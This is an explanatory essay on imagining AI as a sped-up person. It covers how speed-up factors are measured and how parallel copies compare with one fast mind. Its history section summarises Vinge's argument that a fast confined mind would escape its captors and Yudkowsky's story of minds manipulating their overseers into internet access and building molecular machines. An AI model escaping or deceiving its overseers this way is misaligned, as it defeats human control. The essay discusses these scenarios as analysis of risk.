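# Speed-up thought experiments: imagining an AI as a person with more time

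## What a speed-up thought experiment is

A speed-up thought experiment is a way of forecasting what an artificial intelligence (AI) could do by imagining a person who thinks many times faster than everyone else. In the standard illustration, a machine writes software about as well as a competent human programmer but runs a hundred times faster. In one year it does as much thinking as the programmer would in a hundred, so it should finish in that year whatever the programmer could build in a century.

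The method is appealing because it replaces a hard question with one that seems easier. Nobody has met a machine of this kind, but most people have some idea of what a capable colleague could get done with more time. Whether the answer for the colleague also holds for the machine depends on several assumptions, which are easy to miss because it feels so natural to picture the machine as a person.

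### The inference and its assumptions

Written out, the inference runs like this, with X standing for some large project such as a new operating system:

1. A competent programmer could do X in a hundred years.
2. The machine is such a programmer, only a hundred times faster.
3. So the machine can do X in one year.

The speed-up factor, s, is how many times faster than a person the imagined machine does the same work, measured in clock time. If a person needs time T for a job, the machine needs T/s. If T is a hundred years and s is a hundred, the machine needs one year. The disagreements are all about whether T and s mean what they must mean for the argument to work.

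The speed-up s, such as "a hundred times faster", is not well defined until someone says what is being timed. A program might produce text a hundred times faster than a person types but finish a whole project only three times faster. The inference depends on the speed-up for the whole project, but the speed-up for producing text is easier to measure.

Premise 2 is about serial speed, which is how fast one mind can work through steps that each need the result of the one before, as when a programmer traces a fault back to its cause. A hundred parallel copies, meaning instances of the same system running at the same time, also do a hundred years of thinking in a year at ordinary speed. But they are like a hundred programmers with a year each, and X may be a job that a hundred programmers cannot divide among themselves.

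Premise 1 includes a guess about what a programmer would produce in a hundred years, since none has ever worked on anything that long. The obvious estimate is one year's output times a hundred, which assumes that the hundredth year goes as well as the first and that someone still stuck on a problem after five years will solve it given another ninety-five. These assumptions may be harmless for many projects, but they may be badly wrong for a project beyond the person's ability.

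The conclusion also follows only if thinking took up the whole hundred years. Human programmers spend some of their time waiting for a test to run, a customer to reply, or new hardware to arrive. A faster mind does not make the customer reply sooner. If the reply takes a day, the machine loses time in which it could have done a hundred days' thinking, unless it has something else to do.

The remaining assumption, implied by the words "such a programmer, only", is that a human-level machine has a person's whole set of abilities. "Human-level" means only that the machine can do a named job about as well as a competent person. A system could match a programmer at writing code but be much worse at noticing that the customer has asked for the wrong thing, or much better at remembering every line of a large program. In either case, the system is not equivalent to a person with more time, and the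 hundred-year figure needs correcting upwards or downwards.

A whole brain emulation would meet this last assumption almost by definition. It is a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), placed it at the extreme of biological imitation because it would involve a very detailed three-dimensional map of an actual brain. Nobody has made one. Existing AI programmers are agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps to finish a task. A language model produces text one token at a time, and a token is often only part of a word. Nobody copied the model from a particular person, so its likeness to a human programmer has to be checked case by case.

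A subjective year is the amount of thinking a person does in a year, however little clock time it takes, so the programmer in the example gets a hundred subjective years out of one calendar year. Despite the word "subjective", the term implies nothing about conscious experience. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen considers a different question, whether how long an experience feels affects how good or bad it is for the mind having it.

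### History of the idea

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used a sped-up mind to dispute Eric Drexler's claim that people could confine a superhuman machine and still examine and use its results safely. Drexler is known for his work on nanotechnology. Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves shut in at home, with only a limited data connection to captors who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with a way out. Ten such years would last about five minutes for the captors.

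Vinge called this merely faster kind of mind "weak superhumanity", and he did not think it a good guide to the future, though he remarked that many speculations about superintelligence seemed to be based on it. He expected "strong superhumanity" to be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind, and he doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would ever reach a human insight. The weak version was still enough for his argument, because if a mind that is only faster could escape, one that is also better could escape too. The programmer example requires more of the thought experiment, because it uses the sped-up person to estimate how much gets done.

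Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story in which humanity, rather than the AI, is the fast mind. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, or about four million bits, and resumes ten years later. Each burst turns out to be a single frame of video from another universe, where ours is running as a simulation. People have a decade to study each frame. They work out the physics of the senders' world, and over far longer periods they learn to talk to the senders, persuade them to grant internet access, and trick someone on the other side into mixing the ingredients of the first molecular machines. From the time the senders start speaking, this takes three of their days and half a billion human years, a speed-up factor of about sixty billion.

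The story is a poor test of what speed can do by itself. Yudkowsky gives his humans an average IQ of 140 on today's scale, sets almost the whole planet to work on the message, and makes the senders rather dim. He also lets generations replace one another. In the later part, a hundred million people are born into a rotating crew of nine. This civilisation keeps renewing itself for half a billion years, which makes it very different from one programmer with a hundred years to work.

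Yudkowsky says the moral of his story is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently, and that a mind with enough time to think could learn a great deal from very little data. This matters for the programmer, because a machine that can work out a test's result in advance doesn't have to wait for the test. But Yudkowsky decided what his characters could deduce, so the story shows what it would be like if thinking could replace most observation, without showing how often it can.

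Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the most orderly treatment. He defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by something like several factors of ten. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. A millennium is about right if one counts years round the clock, since eight hours multiplied by a million is roughly 913 years. Counting only working hours would make the figure several times larger.

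The same passage describes how the world would look from inside such a mind. A friend drops a teacup, and at ten thousand times normal speed the cup sinks towards the carpet over several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A cup that falls one metre lands in a little under half a second, which comes to about seventy-five minutes at that speed, so Bostrom is being generous, though nothing hangs on it.)

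Slow-motion film can make the same point to people who would never read the book, and some of those who warn about AI have used it that way. Footage shot at 1,300 frames a second and played back at fifty slows people down twenty-six times, and a crowd on a station platform already looks almost like a photograph. At a hundred times, a one-second glance would last a minute and forty seconds. Films and teacups convey well how slow we would seem to a fast mind, and why it might have settled on its next several moves before anyone had finished a sentence. They are less help with the programmer, because we can't work out how much good software would exist at the end of the year from how slow the onlookers seem.

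### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom describes two other ways, besides speed, that a system could far exceed human intellect. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current system across many general fields. His example is MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, with an intelligence as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

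A reading-group guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, uses the simpler example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Bostrom thinks speed is most useful for tasks with many steps that must be done in order, and large numbers for tasks that can be split into parts or need many different skills and perspectives. Higher quality might solve problems that neither speed nor numbers could, though he admits that the idea is unclear because nobody has experienced intelligence above the human range. He also expects that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the others.

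Bostrom says speed superintelligence is the easiest form to picture, but he also remarks that we have no experience of human-level minds that differ much in clock speed. We do have a great deal of experience with collections of human-level minds of various sizes, such as firms, teams and academic fields. This remark matters more for forecasting than his classification does, because evidence about how output grows comes from groups. Any numerical estimate of what a single fast programmer would achieve goes beyond the cases people have observed.

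### Forecasts that use the picture

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made a sped-up workforce central to a widely discussed forecast. It appears in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can.) He thought AI could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, and he estimated how many copies of such an AI the world's computers could run. He expected tens of millions of specialised chips to be available, assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, and arrived at perhaps 100 million human-researcher equivalents.

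He then estimated that the same sort of hardware could instead run a million copies at a hundred times human speed, which is equivalent to the same 100 million at human speed. Better algorithms would increase the speed further. Gemini 1.5 Flash, released a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times faster with similar scores on reasoning tests. So he told his readers to expect, before long, 100 million automated researchers each working at a hundred times human speed and doing a year's work in a few days.

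Aschenbrenner inferred that this workforce could fit a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises by about half an order of magnitude per year, which amounts to five orders of magnitude, or a 100,000-fold gain, over a decade. A hundred million researchers working at a hundred times human speed would do as much thinking as ten billion people, while a leading laboratory has a few hundred. Yet he concludes that progress would be only about ten times faster, mainly because researchers need computing power for experiments and would not have much more of it than before. The thought experiment supplies only the workforce, so the reliability of the tenfold forecast depends on his judgement about everything that would hold that workforce back.

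Aschenbrenner's imagined researchers also have advantages other than speed. They have read every paper in the field, they share what they learn, and nobody has to train them one at a time. He asks the reader to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, a researcher admired at OpenAI, and using a real person's name makes it easy to forget how many of these advantages no actual person has. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the subject, since he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. That is a reason to check his inputs, but it does not make his argument wrong.

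*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, starts from the claim that the laws of nature permit geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, and can copy themselves and exchange experiences. This is a claim about what is possible, with no date or rate of progress.

In *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research institute Forethought bases its argument mostly on the number of AI researchers. It argues that, soon after AI can do AI research by itself, it will be possible to run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress will be much faster than it is today. This argument could hold even if no single copy of the AI ever thought faster than a person. It would be much weaker if AI research turned out to be hard to divide among many workers.

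## What "a hundred times faster" measures

Someone who claims that an AI works a hundred times faster than a person has usually timed one of three things: how fast its components switch, how fast it produces text, or how long it takes to finish a job. The same language model can be millions of times as fast as a person by switching speed, about five to thirty times as fast at producing text, and less than twice as fast at finishing jobs if it often gets them wrong. The programmer example depends on how fast the AI finishes jobs.

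### The speed of components

Bostrom's comparison of neurons with processors, in *Superintelligence*, is probably the best known. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reproduces the passage. A biological neuron fires at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times as many. Signals move along nerve fibres at 120 metres per second or less, but they can travel between processors at the speed of light, two and a half million times as fast.

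Bostrom argues that slow neurons limit the brain to about a hundred sequential steps in anything it does in under a second, so it has to do many things at once. A machine could combine this parallelism with the long chains of fast steps that many of the most useful algorithms in computer science require. He does not conclude that machines will think ten million times faster. The speedup depends on how many processor cycles a machine needs for each thing a neuron does, which can't be determined from the two frequencies.

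If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a calculation that tries to allow for this and arrives at a factor of 10,000:

factor = transistor flips per second ÷ (neuron spikes per second × flips needed per spike)

A transistor, a tiny switch in a chip, can flip billions of times a second. The fastest neurons fire about a hundred spikes a second. At one billion flips a second, a transistor can flip ten million times between one spike and the next. If reproducing the work of one spike took a thousand flips in a row, the machine could still do the work of 10,000 spikes in the time a neuron needs for one.

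The allowance of a thousand steps per spike is deliberately generous. In the simplest model of the brain, each neuron is either firing or not, and hard-wired circuits could update the whole pattern of firing at the speed of transistors. But real spikes vary in strength and rise and fall at different rates, and a brain with hard-wired rules couldn't learn. The website's estimate therefore assumes that hundreds of transistors record the strength of a single spike, and that they change state a thousand times in series as 999 other interactions alter the spike along its path.

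That allowance covers only the information a spike passes on, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. The website says that scientists have no agreed figure for how many flips this computation takes, but that a minimum well over a thousand in series would be surprising. Another thousand flips would reduce the factor to 5,000, and another 99,000 would reduce it to a hundred. The calculation also assumes enough hardware to give every neuron its own circuits, since using the same transistors for many neurons in turn would slow everything down.

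The website presents 10,000 as a rough bound on what physics permits, and it seems reasonable for that purpose. But it can't be used to estimate what an AI programmer will do next year, because nobody knows how to build the device in the calculation.

The philosophers Diane Proudfoot and Jack Copeland (2012) raise a more basic difficulty in *AI's New Promise*. They respond to the futurist claim that a person whose mind had moved into a computer would think a thousand times faster. They reply that nobody knows what a simulation of a brain would have to copy (neurons, parts of cells or even atoms), whether an ordinary computer could reproduce what the brain does, or whether a perfect simulation would have a mind. If very small parts of a neuron matter, a thousand flips per spike may be far too few, and if the simulation doesn't think, faster chips won't speed up any thought. These doubts are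 about copied brains, though, and are weaker when applied to a language model, because people can time its work directly.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post from when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, traces how the speed of an earlier chip, the A100, translates into how fast a language model writes. The A100's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but almost nothing useful happens in one tick. Reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. These delays add up, so even the smallest matrix multiplication (the operation that makes up most of a language model's work) takes about 4.5 microseconds. One large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds.

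A typical large model has around a hundred layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen in order. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, and the model can't start on the next token until they finish, so it produces 50 tokens a second. The chip's clock is about five million times faster than Bostrom's neuron, but the model produces text at a speed a person could almost keep up with.

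### The rate of production

It is harder to say how fast people produce thoughts. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a person processes about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses take in about a billion. (One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options.) *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026), which uses the figure, says that it is an average over activities such as speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube, and notes that many people dislike it. By comparison, a high-quality video stream carries about 8 million bits a second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

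The human figure is so low because it includes only choices that change the outcome of a task. Jiang (2026) uses typing to explain this in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. A very fast typist, at 120 words a minute, presses about ten keys a second. English is predictable enough that each letter carries only about one bit, so this comes to about ten bits a second. Pointing is no faster. People using an ordinary mouse managed 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 test of a brain-controlled pointing device.

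All of these rates measure visible behaviour. Jiang points out that the existing estimates come from people acting through ordinary bodies and tools. There could be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, but nobody has measured its speed. A programmer who stares at the screen for ten minutes and then changes one character has produced hardly any bits, but may have done the hardest thinking of the day.

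Most comparisons with language models use words instead of bits. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* takes 50 tokens a second to be about 20 words a second, and sets this against one word a second for someone typing quickly. (The usual rule of thumb for English, three-quarters of a word per token, would give nearly 40 words.) People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute. The same machine therefore has several different speed-up factors, depending on which human activity one picks:

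| Human activity | Human rate | Factor for a machine at 50 tokens, or 20 words, a second |
|---|---|---|
| Reading silently | about 240 words a minute | 5 |
| Speaking | about 150 words a minute | 8 |
| Typing quickly | about 60 words a minute | 20 |
| Thinking, on Aschenbrenner's assumption | 100 tokens a minute | 30 |

None of these factors applies to other kinds of work. The same commenter notes that computers multiply large whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do.

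Fifty tokens a second is an old figure, and it was never a hard limit. It comes from multiplications large enough to use the chip efficiently, which suits a company serving many customers at once. A company that cares more about delay can leave some of the chip's capacity unused. At 4.5 microseconds each, two hundred multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens a second, though a large model's multiplications are too big to reach that on one A100. Providers that charge more for a fast mode are making much the same trade, and makers of specialised chips try to reduce the capacity lost for a given gain in speed. Rates differ a great deal between models and services, so an estimate made now needs the current rate for the particular model and service.

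An engineer who works on such chips argued in the comments that dedicated hardware could run a model one to two million times faster than a brain. The hardware would need a separate circuit for each of the model's 175 billion connections, which would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Another commenter doubted the design, partly because signals take time to cross that much silicon. The engineer also conceded that nobody would build it for ordinary use, since the same silicon earns more when many slower systems share it.

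Even an up-to-date token rate does not measure thinking, because a person can think for a long time without producing any text, and the computation behind each word differs enormously between a person and a model. The same post estimates that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, a very uncertain figure, and that a language model of the time used 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token. By those estimates, someone typing a word a second does at least several hundred times as much computation per word as the model. One could even argue that the brain is faster, since it has enough capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second.

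Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. Suppose two models find the same fault in a program, one after writing 2,000 tokens at 50 a second and the other after writing 20,000 tokens at 200 a second. The second model writes four times faster but takes a hundred seconds, while the first takes forty. Developers can also raise the token rate by giving a model fewer layers, but this tends to make it less capable. It may then no longer be human-level at the work, in which case the thought experiment doesn't apply to it.

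### The time to finish a task

Timing finished work avoids most of these problems, because it doesn't require defining a thought or counting the tokens in one. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, defines speed this way. Its "superhuman coder" is an AI that does the coding involved in AI research thirty times as fast as the top coder at the company that runs it. The supplement specifies that the AI must finish tasks in a thirtieth of the time, but need not write or think thirty times faster. Coding here includes building an experiment, but not thinking of it or deciding whether it is worth running.

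A system that wrote code ten times faster than the top coder would meet this standard if it made so few false starts that it had to write only a third as much code. A system that wrote a hundred times faster but needed ten times as many drafts would fall short, because it would finish the work only ten times faster.

The definition also requires that the company be able to run thirty times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland say such a system would speed up coding by about 100 times, because there are more copies and each one is as good as the best human coder instead of the average one. The 100× therefore measures the combined effect of all the agents on coding, not the speed of a single agent. They expect research as a whole to speed up by much less.

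Averaging speed-up factors across tasks can also mislead. Suppose an agent does a one-hour task in one minute and a nine-hour task in nine hours. Its speed-up factors are 60 and 1, which average about 30. But a person would need ten hours for both tasks and the agent needs nine hours and one minute, so it is only 1.1 times as fast overall. A forecast of how long a project will take should therefore use total human time divided by total machine time.

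For a single task, the calculation is simply

s = human time ÷ machine time

with both clocks starting when the worker gets the task and stopping when there is a result somebody can use. Suppose a person needs eight hours, or 480 minutes, and an agent makes an attempt in ten minutes. If the attempt always succeeds, s is 48. If only half the attempts succeed and automatic tests reject the bad ones immediately, the agent needs two attempts on average, and s falls to 24. If a person has to spend twenty minutes checking each attempt, two rounds take an hour, and s is 8. In general, if each attempt takes a minutes, each check takes c minutes, and the chance of success is p, the average time is (a + c)/p.

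The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. But an agent may fail because it has misunderstood what the customer wants, in which case it will probably fail the same way again. Suppose the person gives up after one failed attempt and does the job by hand. The average time is then thirty minutes plus half of eight hours, or four and a half hours, and s is about 1.8. The agent still writes its code in ten minutes, so anyone who timed only the writing would still report 48. Mistakes that go unnoticed at first lower s further, since the time spent repairing them later belongs in the machine's total.

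The human time can also be wrong. A programmer who has maintained a piece of software for years may take twenty minutes to fix a problem that would take a capable newcomer an eight-hour day. If the machine takes ten minutes, it is twice as fast as the first person and 48 times as fast as the second. The right comparison depends on whom the machine would replace.

### Working around the clock

A year has 8,760 hours, but a person with a full-time job works about 2,000 of them. Suppose a machine does a hundred times as much as a person in each hour and never stops. In a year it does 876,000 hours' worth of human work, and dividing by 2,000 gives 438 working years. The extra factor of 4.38 comes from the person's nights, weekends and holidays off.

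So "a hundred times faster for a year" can mean 438 working years or 100. It means 100 if it compares calendar times, as in the original example, because the programmer's hundred years already include time off. A machine running all year would then need to be only about 23 times faster hour for hour, since 23 times 4.38 is roughly 100.

The figure of 438 working years also depends on the machine always having something useful to do. If it spent half the year waiting for instructions or for people's replies, the figure would be 219.

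One can easily count a person's time off twice. Suppose a programmer gets a task on Monday morning and hands it in the following Monday morning, after forty hours of work, while an agent takes four hours. The agent is 10 times faster in working hours and 42 times faster by the calendar, because a full week has 168 hours. If the agent runs all year, it has 4.38 times as many hours as a person who works 2,000 hours a year, so it could do 10 times 4.38, or about 44, working years of such work. Multiplying 42 by 4.38 gives 184, which is wrong because the 42 already includes the programmer's nights and weekend.

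The same mistake is possible with published figures. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, comparing companies whose staff work at different speeds, uses a factor of 50 that already includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock. Hour for hour, his imagined workers are about 17 times faster than people, and multiplying the 50 by another 3 or 4 to allow for the nights would count them twice.

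## One fast mind or many ordinary ones

One programmer working at a hundred times human speed does as many hours of thinking in a year as a hundred programmers working at normal speed, but the fast programmer can finish some jobs much sooner. Suppose a program has twenty faults, each hidden behind the one before, and a programmer at normal speed needs a day to find and fix each. The fast programmer clears all twenty in a fifth of a day. The hundred programmers take about twenty days, because nobody can look for the second fault until someone has fixed the first. If the program has a hundred unrelated faults, the group and the fast programmer both finish in a day.

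Katja Grace suggests in *Superintelligence 5* that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. A group can only share out tasks that split into parts, it loses more effort to communication, and it can't finish any single part as quickly as the fast mind could.

A mind that runs a hundred times faster than a person can also imitate a group of a hundred programmers by doing their work in turn. It does the first programmer's hour of work in 36 seconds, then the second's, and finishes all hundred in an hour. This only works if it has all their skills and can keep track of all their work. The group can't imitate the fast mind, because some steps can't begin until earlier ones are finished, however many people are available.

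Grace offers a counterexample that depends on those skills. Groups often include people with different knowledge and approaches, so they can do more productive thinking than one person could. She doesn't count this as an advantage of groups in general, since a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times. It could also study. A programmer working at a hundred times normal speed would finish five years of cryptography training in about eighteen days. And a group of copies of one AI would have little diversity, because its members all start with the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes.

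Her other example is looking up a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit faster than one, depending on how much their times vary. If everyone takes about ten minutes, the quickest of ten people also takes about ten minutes. But if the search is pure luck, like drawing lottery tickets until one wins, ten people will on average succeed ten times sooner than one, as fast as the sped-up person.

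### Why divided work loses output

Most projects have some parts that people can do at the same time and others that must wait for earlier results. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out the consequence in 1967, for computers with several processors. If n workers can divide a share p of the work evenly, and the rest has to happen in order, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

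If a hundred workers can divide 95% of a job among themselves, they finish about 17 times sooner than one worker would, and no number of workers could finish more than 20 times sooner. If they can divide only half of the job, the limit is twice as soon. Making one worker a hundred times faster has no such limit, as long as the steps that must happen in order consist of thinking.

Workers also have to keep one another informed. Frederick Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM, stated Brooks's law in his book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people already doing the work have to teach the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to talk to.

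*Avalon-M1* (2026) includes a formula for how much working time a group loses to talking. If each colleague takes up a share c of a worker's time, and everyone talks to everyone, then a worker in a group of n has 1 − c(n − 1) of the day left for the job. Suppose c is 1%, or about five minutes of an eight-hour day. In a group of fifty, each person has 51% of the day left, so the group does as much work as 25.5 people who never talk. In a group of a hundred, each person has 1% left, so the group does only as much work as one person who never talks.

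Organisations avoid this by having people report to managers instead of to everyone. *Avalon-M1* gives a formula for this structure, under which a hundred people would lose only about 2% of their time to talking. But information takes longer to spread, and two programmers who don't talk may duplicate each other's work or write parts that don't fit together.

Duplicated effort is especially wasteful when the product is an idea. A factory owner who doubles all the workers and machines can at least make twice as many goods. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research may not double the discoveries, because two teams may make the same discovery and the second copy is worth almost nothing. The same is true when two programmers write the same function.

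Suppose the hundred workers who can divide 95% of a job spend 2% of their time talking, half of their parallel work is redundant, and delays add 2% of the job's original length. Together, these losses would make the group about 11 times as fast as one worker, instead of 17 times.

### The parallelisation exponent

Forecasters usually sum up these losses in one number, the parallelisation exponent λ, defined so that n workers achieve as much as one worker sped up n^λ times. At λ = 1, dividing the work loses nothing, and at λ = 0, extra workers add nothing.

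| λ | Effect of doubling the workers | 100 copies equal one worker sped up | 10,000 copies equal one worker sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 0.4 | 1.32 times | 6 times | 40 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 25 times | 631 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

If the copies are also faster than people, their speed multiplies the result. A hundred copies at ten times human speed equal one worker sped up 10 × 100^λ times. At λ = 0.4 this is about 63, whereas multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives 1,000.

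In the scenario *AI 2027*, 330,000 copies of an AI researcher are thinking at 57 times human speed in October 2027. In an online exchange, a critic multiplied these figures, got about 1.6 million person-years of research for that month, and asked what all that work could consist of. One of the scenario's forecasters replied that it depends on how much the researchers lose by working in parallel. If the 330,000 copies get as much done as 100 copies running at 50 times their current speed, the month amounts to about 240 years of work by a team of 100 people. Plain multiplication treats them as 100 copies running at 3,300 times their current speed, which gives nearly 16,000 years.

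The reply implies that λ is about 0.48, because 3,300 times as many researchers as in the team of 100 count as a speed-up of 50, so 3,300^λ = 50. The forecaster offered the 50 as an illustration, so this isn't a measurement. But anyone who multiplies copies by speed and calls the product years of progress has assumed that λ is 1, usually without saying so, and this mistake is among the easiest to spot in such forecasts.

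A single exponent λ is unlikely to hold for groups of every size. At λ = 0.4, a thousand researchers equal a hundred sped up 2.5 times, which seems reasonable. But by the same formula they equal one researcher sped up sixteen times, which is hard to believe. So a value that fits an increase from a hundred researchers to a thousand may be too low for an increase from one to a thousand.

For very large groups the error can go the other way, because n^λ grows without limit and Amdahl's formula does not. If workers can divide 95% of a job, a hundred of them speed it up about as much as an exponent of 0.61 would predict, but ten thousand speed it up only as much as 0.33 would. Trammell criticises the standard economic models of research for having no such ceiling. He writes that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to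 find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

### Where the values come from

Forecasters who use 0.4 trace it vaguely to studies of software engineering. One can get a similar number from COCOMO II, which Frostburg State University's *Lecture 9 — Cost Estimation II* describes as the de facto reference model for estimating software costs. The model raises the program's size to a power, then multiplies the result by a constant and by seventeen adjustments for the project's circumstances.

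One adjustment is for tight deadlines. In the 2000 version, cutting the schedule to 75% of its normal length raises the total effort by 43%. Doing 1.43 times the work in 0.75 of the time takes about 1.9 times as many people, who finish 1.33 times as fast, so λ is about 0.45. Cutting the schedule to 85% of its normal length raises the effort by 14%, which gives a λ of about 0.55.

COCOMO II has no setting for a schedule shorter than 75% of normal, because its designers doubted that extra staff could achieve one. So the 0.45 describes what happens when a manager nearly doubles a team of people. Anyone who uses it to predict what a hundred copies of an AI could do is applying it to a change about fifty times as large and to a different kind of worker.

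Economists who study research have a λ of their own. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the technology's current efficiency, E is research effort, and θ is a constant. A positive β means that progress gets harder as the technology improves. If E doubles, progress is 2^λ times as fast. But in most fields E and A have historically risen together, so a slowdown could mean that λ is low (extra researchers add little) or that β is high (the remaining problems are harder).

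This ambiguity caused an argument in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*. One commenter had counted significant advances using four lists, and estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose about as much, which would put λ near zero. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A λ of zero implies that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, and one of them doubted that it would.

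The evidence for 0.7 is no better. It is a setting in a forecasting model that Kannegieter discusses, where it leads to full automation in 2027 under aggressive assumptions and in 2040 under best-guess assumptions. Some forecasters' low values have a different problem, because they include the effect of a shortage of computing power for experiments. That shortage would also slow a single fast researcher, so these values understate how well a group compares with one.

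Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how well research divides among workers. He proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, to see when the extra agents stop helping. Because the problem and the time would stay fixed, the growing difficulty of a field couldn't be mistaken for losses from dividing the work. Without such measurements, it is hard to rule out any exponent between 0.3 and 0.7 on the number of workers, so a hundred copies could be worth a speed-up of anywhere from 4 to 25 times.

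### Why copies are cheaper than speed

A company running AI programmers can't trade copies for speed at a fixed rate. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. When only one copy is running, fetching takes most of the time. Once the chip has the parameters, it can also produce the next token for many other copies in little extra time. Each token therefore costs the company much less when it runs many copies together than when it runs one alone. A single copy can't use the spare capacity to run faster, because it needs each token before it can start on the next.

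The company can make one copy faster by splitting each calculation among more chips. But the chips then have to spend time exchanging results, so ten times as many chips give less than ten times the speed. Similarly, Trammell argues that more computing power lets an AI research laboratory run more experiments side by side, but that shortening any one experiment takes a technological advance, such as faster chips.

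Suppose a company can afford either a hundred copies at human speed or ten copies at three times human speed. The faster copies do less than a third as much thinking in total. At λ = 0.4 they still achieve more, because 3 × 10^0.4 is about 7.5 and 100^0.4 is only about 6.3. At λ = 0.7 the hundred slower copies achieve more, about 25 compared with 15. The two options are equal when λ is about 0.48.

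Aschenbrenner's forecast includes an exchange of this kind. He suggested that a company willing to give up some efficiency could speed up its automated researchers from about five to about a hundred times human speed by running only a million of them, a figure that already allows for the lost efficiency. The fast researchers would do less thinking in total than the slower ones, but they could still achieve more if λ is low enough.

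### Passing one problem from person to person

The game of relay programming was an early attempt to find out what people lose by sharing a line of thought. The organiser picks a hard problem, such as finding the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are cubes. Each player works on it for a few minutes and then hands it to the next. Only one person works at a time, so every step can use the results of earlier ones. Any loss comes from the handovers, because nobody remembers the whole attempt.

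Ought, a research organisation, built a web application called Relay to study whether people could solve hard problems in small pieces (*Progress update*, 2018). *Solving Math Problems by Relay* reports that groups struggled in a later trial with mathematics problems, but that the cause could have been the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software. It also notes that people have much the same difficulty picking up their own project after a week away; a fast mind with an ordinary memory would therefore not escape it completely.

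### One long attempt or many short ones

Language models allow a cleaner test, in which researchers give a model a fixed number of tokens to use on either one long line of reasoning or many short attempts. This is close to the choice between one fast model and many copies, since a model running a hundred times faster could write one long attempt in the time it takes a hundred copies to write one short attempt each.

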